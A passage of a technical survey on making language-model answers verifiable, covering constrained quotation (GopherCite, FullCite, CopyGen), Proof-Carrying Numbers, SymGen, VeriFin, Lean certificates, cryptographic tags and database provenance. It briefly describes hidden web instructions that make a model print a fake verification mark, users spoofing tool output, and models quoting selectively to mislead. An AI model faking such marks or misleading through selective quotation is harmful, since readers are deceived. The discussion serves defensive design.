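The word "opened" occurs twice, so the software has to track both places until it reaches the year, which differs between them. If the model continued past 1869, at each step it could only copy the next word or end the quotation, and after 1893 it could only end the quotation.

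A model that would wrongly date the Suez Canal's opening to 1870 cannot put that year in the quotation, because the source does not contain it. But its answer can still give the year as 1893 and quote "opened in 1893" as evidence, because the source uses those words about the Corinth Canal.

The guarantee also depends on the code. Real tokens are often pieces of words, so an implementation has to stop a quotation from starting at "safe" inside "unsafe". GopherCite's mask was an unfinished prototype, and Menick and colleagues still had to penalize wrong titles, inexact quotations and empty quotations during training. The examples that first taught Gopher the format also included quotations with an ellipsis in place of omitted text. Each fragment is exact, but the source has other text between the fragments.

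The order of the three parts matters too. The claim comes first, so the model has already committed to an answer when it chooses a quotation. Menick and colleagues state that their method does not try to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the claim, so post-rationalization could easily occur.

### What human raters made of the answers

DeepMind began by prompting Gopher with a few examples and paying people to pick out the good answers. It then fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 of these. After that short training, about 75% of the model's quotations were exact even without the mask, which was needed for the rest. The researchers then trained a smaller reward model on some 33,000 comparisons between answers to predict which one a person would prefer. They used it to train GopherCite further by reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many candidate answers.

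Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed both tests for 115 factual questions people had typed into Google and 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The margins of error are roughly six to eight percentage points.

| Version | Factual questions | Explanations |
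|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best result when choosing among 16 or 64 candidates | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Answers and evidence chosen by people | 83.5% | not available |

The quotation rules were the same throughout, so the gain of about 30 points came from the learned parts of the system. The system could also decline to answer when the reward model gave its best candidate a low score. When it declined roughly 30% of questions, more than 90% of the remaining factual answers and more than 80% of the remaining explanations passed.

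The mask may hurt a model that has not learned to quote. When the researchers only prompted Gopher and constrained its quotations, 21% of its explanations passed. When Gopher wrote just the answer and software then picked the most similar sentences from the page, 42% passed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second method also chose among eight candidate answers. Still, copying by software also produced exact quotations, without constraining the model.

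### FullCite's three strategies

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) compared these options more systematically in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. Their framework, FullCite, requires a citation after every claim, giving a document's identifier and a verbatim passage from that document. They tested three ways to get such citations from two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

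With prompting alone, the model receives instructions and nothing enforces them. With constrained decoding, a state machine like GopherCite's tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a passage, and restricts the next token accordingly. With alignment afterwards, the model writes freely, and software then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. It measures similarity by comparing the set of words in the quotation, A, with the set in the passage, B:

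$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The software makes the replacement if J is at least 0.7. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence in a report on schools refers to "culturally responsible learning environments", and the model quotes it with "responsive" instead of "responsible". The two versions share 13 of their 15 distinct words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so J is 0.87 and the software restores the original.

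The same example shows how a mask can leave a model unable to finish a sentence. A few lines earlier, the report uses "Inclusive and culturally responsive learning environments" as a heading. The mask would let the model write "responsive" because the heading matches so far, then block the rest of the sentence because different text follows the heading. The model could only stop after six words or copy the wrong passage. Yeginbergen and colleagues say their constrained version rejects this output and starts again, so it seems to combine masking with checks and restarts.

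The researchers ran the three strategies on ASQA (580 ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (678 biomedical questions with five research documents each) and ExpertQA (about 1,500 questions from 32 fields). BioASQ comes with the evidence already marked. For the other two, a GPT model extracted the evidence. The researchers then reviewed it by hand and dropped about 850 questions whose documents did not state the answer explicitly. The evidence-span F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the quoted passages overlap with the marked ones.

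| Model and dataset | Prompted | Constrained | Aligned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 6.18 | 17.35 | 24.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 5.56 | 27.23 | 28.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ASQA | 12.42 | 29.99 | 41.80 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BioASQ | 28.84 | 20.76 | 20.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ExpertQA | 16.01 | 27.34 | 30.13 |

Enforcement helped in five of the six cases, with a very large gain for Qwen on ASQA, but it made Gemma worse on BioASQ. Alignment, which does not use the mask, did almost as badly there, so the loss probably comes from something the two strategies share, such as requiring a quotation after every claim. Alignment scored higher than constrained decoding in every row, though sometimes only slightly. The constrained scores are low even though all the surviving quotations are exact, because the models often copied perfectly from a passage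 that was not the evidence.

Two older methods beat FullCite on some datasets. In one, Gemma writes an answer without citations, and an ordinary search program then copies the most similar sentences from the documents, so the quotations are exact. This method scored 75.07 on ASQA, higher than anything in the table. It also beat every FullCite strategy on ExpertQA, though not on BioASQ. The other method, ReClaim, trains separate models to write claims and evidence, and constrains the output. With Qwen it beat constrained FullCite on all three datasets, most clearly on BioASQ (43.96 against 17.35). With Gemma it did well only on ASQA. ReClaim's citations contain a passage but no document identifier, so it solves an easier problem. Still, its results with Qwen suggest that teaching a model which passage to choose can matter more than the mask.

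### Retries, refusals and the first two documents

When a constrained or aligned answer breaks the rules, FullCite discards it and has the model start over, up to three times. Each time it raises the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, by 0.5 from an initial 0.7. This gives the model a chance to take a different route, but the temperature reaches 2.2 by the last attempt, which makes careful writing less likely. If every attempt fails, the user gets a fixed message that the documents cannot answer the question.

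On ASQA, 56.6% of questions ended in a refusal with constrained decoding and 41.7% with alignment, compared with 0.2% with prompting. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining documents may still lack explicit evidence, in which case refusing is right. But constrained decoding and alignment were given the same questions and documents, so the strictness of the format must explain part of the 15-point gap between them. On BioASQ, at most 5% of questions ended in a refusal.

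Enforcement did improve coverage. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, prompted models cited a source in only 36% of their answers, and constrained models in 90%. But the score for giving the right yes or no fell from 81.8 to 63.9. Yeginbergen and colleagues regard the higher score as an artefact, since a correct answer without a source does not fulfil the task. The drop still matters to a doctor who needs the right answer. On BioASQ questions that ask for a specific fact, however, the constrained answers were closer to the reference answers than the prompted ones were.

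No strategy changed which documents the models cited most. On BioASQ, the first two of the five documents received 81.8% of citations with prompting and 83.9% with constrained decoding, compared with 40% if citations were spread evenly. Earlier research had found that models use material in the middle of a long input poorly, and requiring exact quotations doesn't correct that. Five exact quotations from such a system may therefore come mostly from the documents the search engine ranked highest.

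### CopyGen: where to start and where to stop

Models make mistakes in copying a passage even when the user specifies it. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific papers, blocks of code and random strings that look like security keys. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target completely. One kind of error is drift, where the model substitutes a likelier token in the middle of a passage, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in one key. Another is overrunning, where the model copies accurately but continues past the end of the passage. Models also stopped too early, for instance at the full stop after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure.

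Their remedy, CopyGen, is a small trained add-on to a model whose own weights stay the same. It divides copying into three decisions.

To decide when to copy, software finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If that stretch has at least five tokens, a small network chooses between copying and ordinary writing. Another network makes a deliberately rough prediction of how far to copy. On scientific papers, the median proposal with Qwen3-8B was 197 tokens, of which the next stage typically kept about 140.

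To decide when to stop, CopyGen runs the proposed tokens through the model and computes a margin for each one:

$$\Delta = o(\text{source token}) - \max_{\text{other tokens}} o$$

Here o is the model's raw score for a token. The margin is positive if the model would have chosen the source token anyway. Most correctly copied tokens have a large margin, and the errors cluster near zero. A third network therefore adds a correction b, and CopyGen keeps copying as long as Δ + b is above zero. Suppose the capital P in the key has a margin of −0.2 because the model gives a small p a slightly higher score. With a correction of +1, CopyGen still copies the capital P. Now suppose the first word after a requested clause in the contract has a margin of +0.3. A correction of −1 stops the copying before that word.

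CopyGen raises the success rate but doesn't guarantee success. Any text it copies comes straight from the source, but learned networks determine whether copying starts and where it ends, and when they don't trigger copying, the model generates ordinary tokens. Exact matches rose from 51.9% to 70.3% on average across three models, and from 91.3% to 95.2% for models already fine-tuned on these tasks. The gains also depend on the training data. When Zhang and colleagues left contracts out of CopyGen's training, it did not improve Qwen3-8B's performance on contracts.

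A hard mask, which allowed only continuations found in the source, did not solve the problem either. It averaged 51.6%, about the same as no intervention, and scored zero on contracts, probably because the contract task required the clauses inside JSON. JSON needs extra characters that the source does not contain, such as a backslash before a quotation mark, and a mask based only on the source text blocks them.

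Models seem to have more trouble with the format and with where a quotation starts and ends than with copying characters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the test, reproduced 99% of the random keys but only 56% of the contract clauses. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score on contracts from 16% to 96%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the best commercial models of late 2026, which may do better.

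CopyGen also speeds up generation, which is unusual for a safeguard. It outputs each accepted stretch of text at once, which raised the average speed about 15-fold in the basic set-up and nearly sixfold in software already optimized for serving models.

### Training models to quote

Another approach trains the model to quote more without constraining its output. Zhang, Marone and colleagues tried this in *Verifiable by Design* (2024), without giving the model any documents. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has a model write several answers to a question, measures what share of each answer's 25-character sequences appears in Wikipedia, and trains the model to prefer the answers with more overlap. On questions from Google users, Llama 2's average overlap rose from 34.9% to 54.5%.

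With Quote-Tuning, the quotations come from parametric memory, and nothing forces them to be exact. Software can check afterwards which stretches occur in Wikipedia, so a reader could see what is copied. But the score is a weak guide to accuracy. A sentence of 100 characters contains 76 overlapping sequences of 25 characters, and a wrong digit in the middle spoils only 25 of them. A sentence copied from Wikipedia with one digit of a year changed could therefore still score 67%. The score also doesn't distinguish many short matches from a few long ones, as the researchers acknowledge. Quote-Tuning is now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that training can change how much a model quotes.

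*GenProve* trains a model to state how it uses its sources. After each sentence, the model lists the numbers of the supporting document and sentence, and labels the relation as quotation, compression (a summary of the source) or inference (a conclusion drawn from it). *GenProve* fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on 12,540 annotated answers, then applies reinforcement learning with one reward for resembling the reference answer and another for matching its source labels. Both rewards were necessary. Without the first, the labels became more accurate but the answers moved much further from the references.

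Another language model then graded the labels from 0 to 5.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |

Training helped most where the untrained models were weakest, but *GenProve* still reports a wide gap between how well models quote and how well they infer. The gap may be overstated, because the grader penalizes a model for omitting a type of relation that the reference contains, even if the model cited the right sentence under another label. The "quotation" label also permits small changes of wording, so it does not require a verbatim match.

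An exact-quotation rule helps least with inference. If a conclusion follows from two sentences in different documents, neither sentence states it, so the reader still has to judge the reasoning even when both are quoted exactly. Some claims have no suitable quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupations to support.

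### Exact quotations that mislead

Suppose a medical review contains this sentence:

> "Early reports that the drug prevents strokes have not held up in larger trials."

Suppose a model claims that the drug prevents strokes and quotes "the drug prevents strokes", which matches the source character for character. GopherCite's mask would allow the quotation, because the model can start and stop at any word. FullCite also requires at least 20 characters, which the quotation meets with 25.

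Quoting whole sentences, as Claude's Citations feature does with ordinary text, would expose this error. But a model can also mislead by choosing which sentences to quote. If the review reported in one sentence that the drug halved strokes in patients under 60, and in the next that it did nothing for anyone older, the model could quote only the first and leave a 75-year-old reader with the wrong impression. Longer excerpts reduce this risk, but they take longer to read, and quotations are partly meant to save the reader time.

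Some of GopherCite's answers left out important context. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave this as the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* exactly. Raters judged both answers plausible and supported. Across the full set of trick questions that included these two, they judged 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were both true and informative.

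The training could do little to discourage such quotations. Raters saw the quotation and the page's title, and the reward model received the selected evidence, but neither had the rest of the page, so a quotation was not scored lower for leaving out a next sentence that undercut it. The format also encouraged such quotations. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a truthful answer would have had nothing to quote.

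Menick and colleagues suggest adding a second model that searches for quotations that contradict the claim. A mask could also keep this model's quotations exact, but whether the model found the relevant sentence would again depend on training.

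## Proof-Carrying Numbers: checking figures outside the model

Figures need a looser check than quotations. The World Bank's database lists the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.69201612823412%, and a good answer would round this to 5.7% or 5.69%. A mask that allowed only exact copying would make the model write all fourteen decimal places. Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN), a World Bank protocol from September 2025, lets the model write the number freely. Ordinary code then compares it with the database value and displays a verification mark only if the two match under a stated rule.

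Solatorio, who works in the World Bank's data group, set out the protocol in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025). It treats wrong figures as a presentation problem, because a model can retrieve the right value and still print a different one. The World Bank now uses the protocol in Data360 Chat, a chatbot for its own statistics.

### Claims, tags and four matching rules

When a user asks for a statistic, the model queries a database server, which returns each figure as a structured claim, c. Each claim has its own identifier and records the indicator (such as GDP growth), the country or other entity (such as the Philippines), and the time (such as 2024). It also contains the figure itself, called the reference value, v\*, along with its unit and details such as the dataset version. The prompt instructs the model to wrap every figure from the data in a tag that carries the claim's identifier.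 Solatorio calls a tagged figure a claim-bound token and an untagged one a bare number.

Before the answer reaches the screen, a program finds the tags, looks up each identifier among the claims that the server returned, and compares the two numbers. Let v̂ be the number inside the tag, converted to the claim's unit. There are four possible rules:

| Rule | The number matches if |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\hat{v} = v^*$ |
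| Rounded to d decimals | $\text{round}_d(\hat{v}) = \text{round}_d(v^*)$ |
| Alias | $\hat{v} \cdot s = v^*$ for some permitted scale s, such as a thousand |
| Tolerance | $\lvert \hat{v} - v^* \rvert \le \max(\delta, \rho \lvert v^* \rvert)$, and the token includes a word such as "about" |

The tolerance rule uses the wider of two margins, an absolute one (δ) and a relative one (ρ). With a reference value of 5.7, a δ of 0.2 and a ρ of 5%, the relative margin is wider, at 0.285, so "about 5.5%" passes and "about 6%" fails.

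A policy states which comparison rules are permitted. According to the World Bank's blog post on the protocol, the policy accompanies the data, so a statistics office can decide how far others may round its figures. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and one decimal for economic growth. The program marks a figure as verified if a permitted rule holds and displays a warning if the comparison fails. Bare numbers appear unmarked.

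### The Philippine example

Solatorio's worked example simplifies the growth figure to 5.7%. The table applies three policies to that claim. The rows for 5.74 and 6.4 are additions to the paper's example.

| What the model writes | Exact | One decimal | Nearest whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7, tagged | verified | verified | verified |
| 5.74, tagged | warning | verified | verified |
| 6, tagged | warning | warning | verified |
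| 6.4, tagged | warning | warning | verified |
| 5.7, no tag | no mark | no mark | no mark |

Under the last policy, 6.4 passes because the rule rounds both numbers to 6. A user would then see a verification mark beside a growth rate that is 0.7 points too high and looks precise to one decimal. The fix is to round only the reference value and require the displayed number to equal the result. Then 6 would still pass, but 6.4 would fail.

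The alias rule has a similar gap. Taken literally, its formula accepts "12 people" for a reference value of 12,000, because 12 times a thousand is 12,000 and the formula doesn't require the word "thousand" to appear. The tolerance rule, by contrast, does require the word "about".

Strict rules have the opposite problem of flagging correct figures. In the paper's demonstration with live data, the model wrote 5.69%, and the program attached a warning because the policy required all fourteen decimal places. Readers who saw too many of these warnings would learn to ignore them.

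### Why the proofs are short

Solatorio proves several theorems about the labelling program. Let C be the set of claims, t a number in the answer and Π the policy, and let R(t, c; Π) equal 1 if some permitted rule matches t to claim c. The soundness theorem is

$$t \text{ labelled verified} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, c \in C : R(t, c; \Pi) = 1$$

The fail-closed theorem covers the other cases. If a number has no valid claim reference, refers to a claim that does not exist, or fails the comparison, the program labels it unverified. A third theorem states that loosening a policy can add verified numbers but never remove one.

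The first two proofs take a sentence or two each. The program awards the mark in only one place, after finding a match, and treats everything else as unverified by default. The proofs need no assumptions about the model, so they hold even if it is error-prone or even adversarial. The program also takes little compute, since each number needs one lookup and one comparison.

The mechanism's simplicity makes it easy to audit. But "verified" is defined as R equals 1, so the theorems can establish no more than the matching rules do. The World Bank's code repository, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, lists the protocol as "formally verified". Software engineers usually reserve that phrase for a computer-checked proof about the code itself, while Solatorio's paper offers brief arguments about the protocol.

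### A matching number in a wrong sentence

The claim contains the indicator, the entity and the time, but the four rules compare only the values. If the model writes that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% in 2024 and tags the figure with the Philippine claim, the program marks the figure as verified. It would do the same if the sentence were about inflation, or said that the economy shrank by 5.7%.

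The paper's demonstration contains a mild case of this. The model wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although the record it received does not describe the figure as a projection. Under a one-decimal policy, the number would have received its mark with the word "projected" beside it.

PCN also doesn't guarantee that the model took the number from the source. The World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*, a guide to the software, says the verified badge means that the number "came from a tool result you can trace", but the program establishes only that the number equals a tool result. If a model produced 5.7% from its training and attached the right identifier, the number would get the same badge.

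Readers can catch some of these errors because the interface can show the claim's details when they point at the mark. The details would show the Philippines for the sentence about Indonesia, and 5.7 for the figure given as 6.4. But readers who see the mark have less reason to check.

Bare numbers depend even more on the reader's attention. In a paragraph with nine verified figures and one bare one, the reader has to notice that a mark is missing. How many figures get a tag depends on how the model was trained. Solatorio reports that prompting or light fine-tuning produced tags with "reasonable recall" in early experiments, but gives no figures. A stricter display could highlight every untagged digit, but it would also highlight dates and list numbers, and it would miss quantities in words, such as "doubled". Calculated figures are also a gap, because if the model subtracts one year's growth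 from another's, no claim contains the result. Solatorio leaves such cases to future work.

### SymGen: letting software write the number

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method, SymGen, that prevents the model from miswriting a figure by having it write a placeholder instead. The model receives structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, in which every value has a field name. Where a value belongs in the text, the model writes the field's name in double curly brackets, and a parser replaces it with the value. For instance, "{{visitor.city}}" becomes "Portland".

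SymGen's guarantee is stronger than PCN's in one respect. The displayed digits come from the record, whatever the model remembers, so the model could not display 6.4 by referring to a field that contains 5.7. If someone corrects the record and reruns the parser, the digits change too. The model can also write simple calculations on fields, such as the sum of two quarters' points, for the parser to carry out. But the model still chooses the field and writes the rest of the sentence as ordinary text, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

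Three of the researchers checked the field references in 20 game summaries and judged 99.77% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.52% for GPT-4. A simple program that attributed each number in the finished text to any field with that value was right only 35% to 46% of the time. In a basketball table, many players have the same number of rebounds, so a value alone often doesn't identify its source. PCN has this weakness too, since a tag with the wrong identifier passes if the wrong record has the same value as the right one.

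The weaker model had more trouble writing references to data fields. On 32 questions about company data, with no examples to follow, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers to 94% when it wrote normally and 66% when it wrote references. GPT-4 dropped from 94% to 88%. Both models are long out of date, and current ones would probably lose less accuracy.

SymGen's user study is the best available evidence on whether readers would catch the Indonesian error. Sixty people each checked four game summaries, and in two of them they could point at a number to see the field behind it. To create errors, the researchers had swapped one reference for another whose value differed by no more than two, so the display showed the wrong field, much as PCN's would show the Philippines. With the display, people finished 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but they were no more likely to find the error.

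### VeriFin: looking up the figure independently

In PCN and SymGen, the model that writes the answer also chooses the record. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) separate these tasks in *VeriFin*, a system that checks answers about company accounts. American companies file their accounts in XBRL, a machine-readable format that labels every figure with its concept, reporting period and unit.

A language model reads the question and the filing and proposes which figures and formula the answer requires. Code then looks for filed figures with the right concept, period and unit. It accepts only formulas stated in the question, declared in the filing or included in a list of standard definitions. If the code cannot establish a figure or the formula, VeriFin abstains. Otherwise it computes the expected value and compares the answer with it, using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of mathematical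 constraints can all be true.

Suppose a question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in its 2025 financial year. VeriFin adds $34,550 million for research and development to $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, which gives $62,151 million. It tolerates a difference of half a unit in the last place the filing reports, here half a million dollars. If the model answered with the 2024 total of $57,467 million, which appears in the same table, VeriFin would reject it. PCN would verify that figure if the model tagged it with the 2024 claim.

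Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, an open model. VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no incorrect ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct and 87 incorrect ones. The test favoured VeriFin, because the researchers built the questions from the sums that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin takes its formulas from the same place. In a smaller set drawn from FinanceBench, an existing benchmark, VeriFin accepted none of the 21 wrong answers, while the other methods accepted between 4 and 21 of them.

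The guarantee still depends on how a learned model interprets the question. If that model misidentifies the year the user means, the code can confirm a figure for the wrong year. VeriFin also needs a specific question with a numerical answer, whereas PCN can check every tagged figure in a long report.

### Lean certificates for the steps around a model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies formal proof more widely. Its framework draws what Koomullil calls a trust boundary around the model. Nothing inside the boundary is guaranteed, but once the model's output is structured, statements about it can be proved by a program written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The framework's 22 types of certificate cover matters such as evidence for claims, the stability of search results and the safety of an agent's actions.

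One certificate addresses answers that look well supported but contradict their own evidence. In Koomullil's example, a clinical tool reports 95% support for a recommendation, but the drug label it retrieved contradicts the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the range for the drug. The framework splits an answer into claims, and a learned model judges whether the evidence supports or contradicts each one. A proof guarantees that the Lean program then blocks the answer if the weighted share of contradicted claims exceeds a threshold.

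The proof covers the calculation and treats the judgements about each claim as assumptions. Koomullil identifies five such assumptions across the framework, and no proof removes them. For example, the framework assumes that the system splits answers into claims correctly and recognizes support and contradiction. Each certificate lists the assumptions it uses, so an auditor can see what to test.

Koomullil tested the evidence certificate on questions from HotpotQA, a public benchmark, after adding contradictions to the material. The certificate caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of other answers to catch every contradiction. These results come from the fifth version of the test, after Koomullil had revised the hypotheses, so they are weaker evidence than results from a first attempt would have been.

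A system can fail even when its proofs are valid. In a test on file operations, the Lean-checked program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28% for an ordinary list of forbidden patterns. It missed the remaining third, even though its proofs held, because its rules did not define those actions as unsafe. PCN's rules fail in the same way on the sentence about Indonesia.

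### Why the mark must come from outside the text

A verification mark is worthless if the model can write it. Models have seen many ticks and "verified" labels in their training data, and a web page could contain hidden instructions to write one. Kawada and Kellis give a general argument for why careful reading cannot solve this problem. They distinguish between the origin stated in a message, the origin implied by the message's position in the conversation, and an authenticated origin, which someone has established by means outside the text.

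Suppose a message comes either from a tool or from a user, each equally likely, and a reader has only the text to go on. Let Q₁ be the probability distribution of texts from the tool and Q₀ that of texts from the user. The lowest error rate that any method of telling them apart can achieve is

$$P_{\text{err}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \text{TV}(Q_1, Q_0)\bigr)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. If a user imitates the tool perfectly, TV is 0 and the error rate is one half, the same as guessing. A more capable reader would do no better, because the text contains no information about which of them wrote it.

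A model's answer can depend on where the user says a number came from. Kawada and Kellis gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer from the user. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the user attributed it to a calculator ("my calculator showed") than when the user stated it as a belief ("I believe the answer is"). The median difference was 17.6 percentage points, although the models had no evidence that a calculator existed.

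PCN avoids the problem by having the display code compute the mark from claims that software has collected directly from tool results. Solatorio's robustness theorem states that no symbol or HTML in the model's text can make the program label an unverified number as verified. This is true of the program's label, but readers also see the model's own text, and the paper's sample code strips imitation marks only inside claim tags. If the model typed a tick after a number outside those tags, readers would see it unless another part of the interface removed it. A safer design would also give the real mark a form that text can't reproduce, such as a separate panel.

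### Signatures and authentication codes

The display code still has to trust the claims it receives. If an attacker changed the growth figure in the database server's response to 9%, the model could copy 9%, and the display code would verify it. Cryptography can protect the claims from this kind of tampering.

Kawada and Kellis suggest a message authentication code, a short tag that the tool computes from its output and a secret key. Software outside the conversation recomputes the tag with the same key to check it. By their bound, someone without the κ-bit key has at most a 2^−κ chance of producing a valid tag, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit key. The result of the check must also stay outside the conversation, because anyone able to write in the conversation could imitate a result reported to the model as ordinary text.

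An authentication code suits a tool and an application under the same control, because whoever can check a tag can also create one. A public data provider would instead use a digital signature, which it creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Solatorio includes signatures as an optional extension to PCN, along with Merkle proofs, which let a provider commit to a whole table with one short value. For a table of a million rows, the provider can then prove that a particular row belongs to it with about 20 more short values.

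With this extension, the program marks a number as verified only if it matches a claim and the claim's signature or Merkle proof is valid. Solatorio's theorem about the extension relies on the standard assumption that nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same hash (the short fingerprint that Merkle proofs use). The signature has to cover the country, the year and the unit as well as the value, or an attacker could attach a genuine value to another country.

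Signing the data would not be enough on its own, because the model rewrites the figure after the signature has been checked. PCN's comparison catches changes to the digits. A signature also cannot show whether the provider made a mistake or has since published a revision. The false sentence about Indonesia would still pass every check, because its tag leads to an authentic Philippine record.

### Proving which model ran

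A different kind of cryptographic proof can show that an output came from a specified model. Someone who pays for a large model on a rented server cannot easily tell whether the provider ran a cheaper one. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which certifies that a computation was correct and need not reveal its private inputs.

DeepProve generates proofs for two small models, GPT-2 at about 174 tokens a minute and Gemma 3 at about 86. At the slower speed, a 300-token answer takes about three and a half minutes to prove. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

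Such a proof rules out a substituted model or an altered output, but it does not identify the source of a statement. If the prompt contains the Philippine growth figure and the model outputs 5.7%, the proof is valid whether that number came from the prompt or from the model's training.

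## GraphRAGProv: recording how a query produced an answer

VeriFin recomputes a figure to check what a model wrote. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) instead uses a database to compute the answer to a question about ordinary text. A language model turns the text into a database and the question into a query. The database then returns the answer with a formula that records which stored statements it combined, and how. This kind of formula comes from database research in the 2000s.

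### Why-provenance and how-provenance

The simplest account of where a query result came from is its lineage, a list of every stored record that contributed. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the weakness of lineage with a travel website's database. A query for agencies that offer boat trips returns BayTours, and the lineage contains the agency's record and the records of its two boat trips, to Santa Cruz and Monterey. Either trip would have been enough for BayTours to be returned, but the lineage does not show that.

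Why-provenance is a set of groups of records, where each group alone is sufficient to produce the result. BayTours has two such groups, the agency with the Santa Cruz trip and the agency with the Monterey trip.

How-provenance also records how the query combined the records. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents it as a polynomial with one variable for each stored record. Multiplication means the query used the records together, and addition means there are alternative derivations. If t is the agency and u and v are the trips, the polynomial for BayTours is tu + tv.

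Coefficients count derivations that use the same records, and powers count how many times a derivation uses a record. One result in Green and colleagues' main example has the polynomial 2r² + rs, so the query can derive it in three ways, two of which use record r twice. Another result has the polynomial 2s² + rs. Both results have the same lineage, r and s, but if r is wrong, the first has no derivation left, while the second still has two.

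### Four statements from three documents

Take an invented question: where was the architect of the town museum born? Three documents yield four statements.

| Variable | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| a | A | The museum's architect was Anna Maes |
| b₁ | B | The museum's architect was Anna Maes |
| b₂ | B | Anna Maes was born in Ghent |
| c | C | Anna Maes was born in Ghent |

The query has two steps. It looks for a person who was the museum's architect, then for the city where that person was born. Either a or b₁ will do for the first step, and either b₂ or c for the second, so the polynomial for the answer "Ghent" is

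$$(a + b_1)(b_2 + c) = ab_2 + ac + b_1b_2 + b_1c$$

If the publisher of document B retracts it, we set both of its variables to zero:

$$(a + 0)(0 + c) = ac$$

The answer is still Ghent, but only one of its four derivations remains. Before the retraction, any single document could have been removed without losing the answer. Now the answer depends on both A and C.

A small change in the documents gives a different outcome. Suppose the museum had two architects, both born in Ghent. Document A names Anna Maes as an architect (a), and document B gives her birthplace (b₂). Document B also names Jan Peeters as an architect (b₁), and document C gives his birthplace (c). The polynomial is then ab₂ + b₁c. All four statements still contribute, so the lineage looks the same as before, but without document B the polynomial is zero and the answer disappears.

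Green and colleagues prove that, for queries that select, combine and merge records, putting values into the polynomial gives the same result as attaching those values to the records and running the query again. By contrast, finding out what a language model would have answered without document B requires running the model again.

The theorem covers more than deletion, because it holds for any values whose "addition" and "multiplication" obey a few basic rules of arithmetic. Suppose we score our trust in A, B and C at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and treat addition as taking the higher score and multiplication as taking the lower. Ghent then scores 0.8, because its best derivation is as trustworthy as the less trusted of the two statements it uses. Why-provenance would be enough for this and for deletion, but counting requires the full polynomial. For example, a database that holds several copies of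 a record must work out how many copies of the result to return.

The polynomial also depends on how the query is worded. In an example adapted from Cheney and colleagues, one query asks for every tour, and another asks for every tour whose company offers at least one tour. Both return the same tours. But if a company offers tours t and u, the polynomial for the first tour is t under the first query and t² + tu under the second, which makes u look like part of the evidence even though it is irrelevant. Cheney and colleagues note that the smallest sufficient groups of records are the same for all equivalent queries, so those groups are safer to show a reader.

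### From text to an answer

Many existing GraphRAG systems turn documents into a knowledge graph, a collection of subject-relation-object facts. They use the graph to choose the input for a language model, which then writes the answer. GraphRAGProv instead returns the query result itself as the answer, and it doesn't fall back on a language model if the query finds nothing.

A language model first reads each passage and extracts statements. From "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director", it can extract that Alaouié's nationality is Lebanese. The word "nationality" does not occur in the sentence, so the model must infer the relation. It must also supply quotations for the subject, the relation and the object. Ordinary code then searches the passage for each quotation and records its exact position. If the code can't find a quotation, it prompts the model for a correction, and it never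 counts a quotation as exact evidence without locating it.

Each extraction gets its own identifier. If two passages state the same fact, the database keeps both extractions, as with a and b₁ in the museum example.

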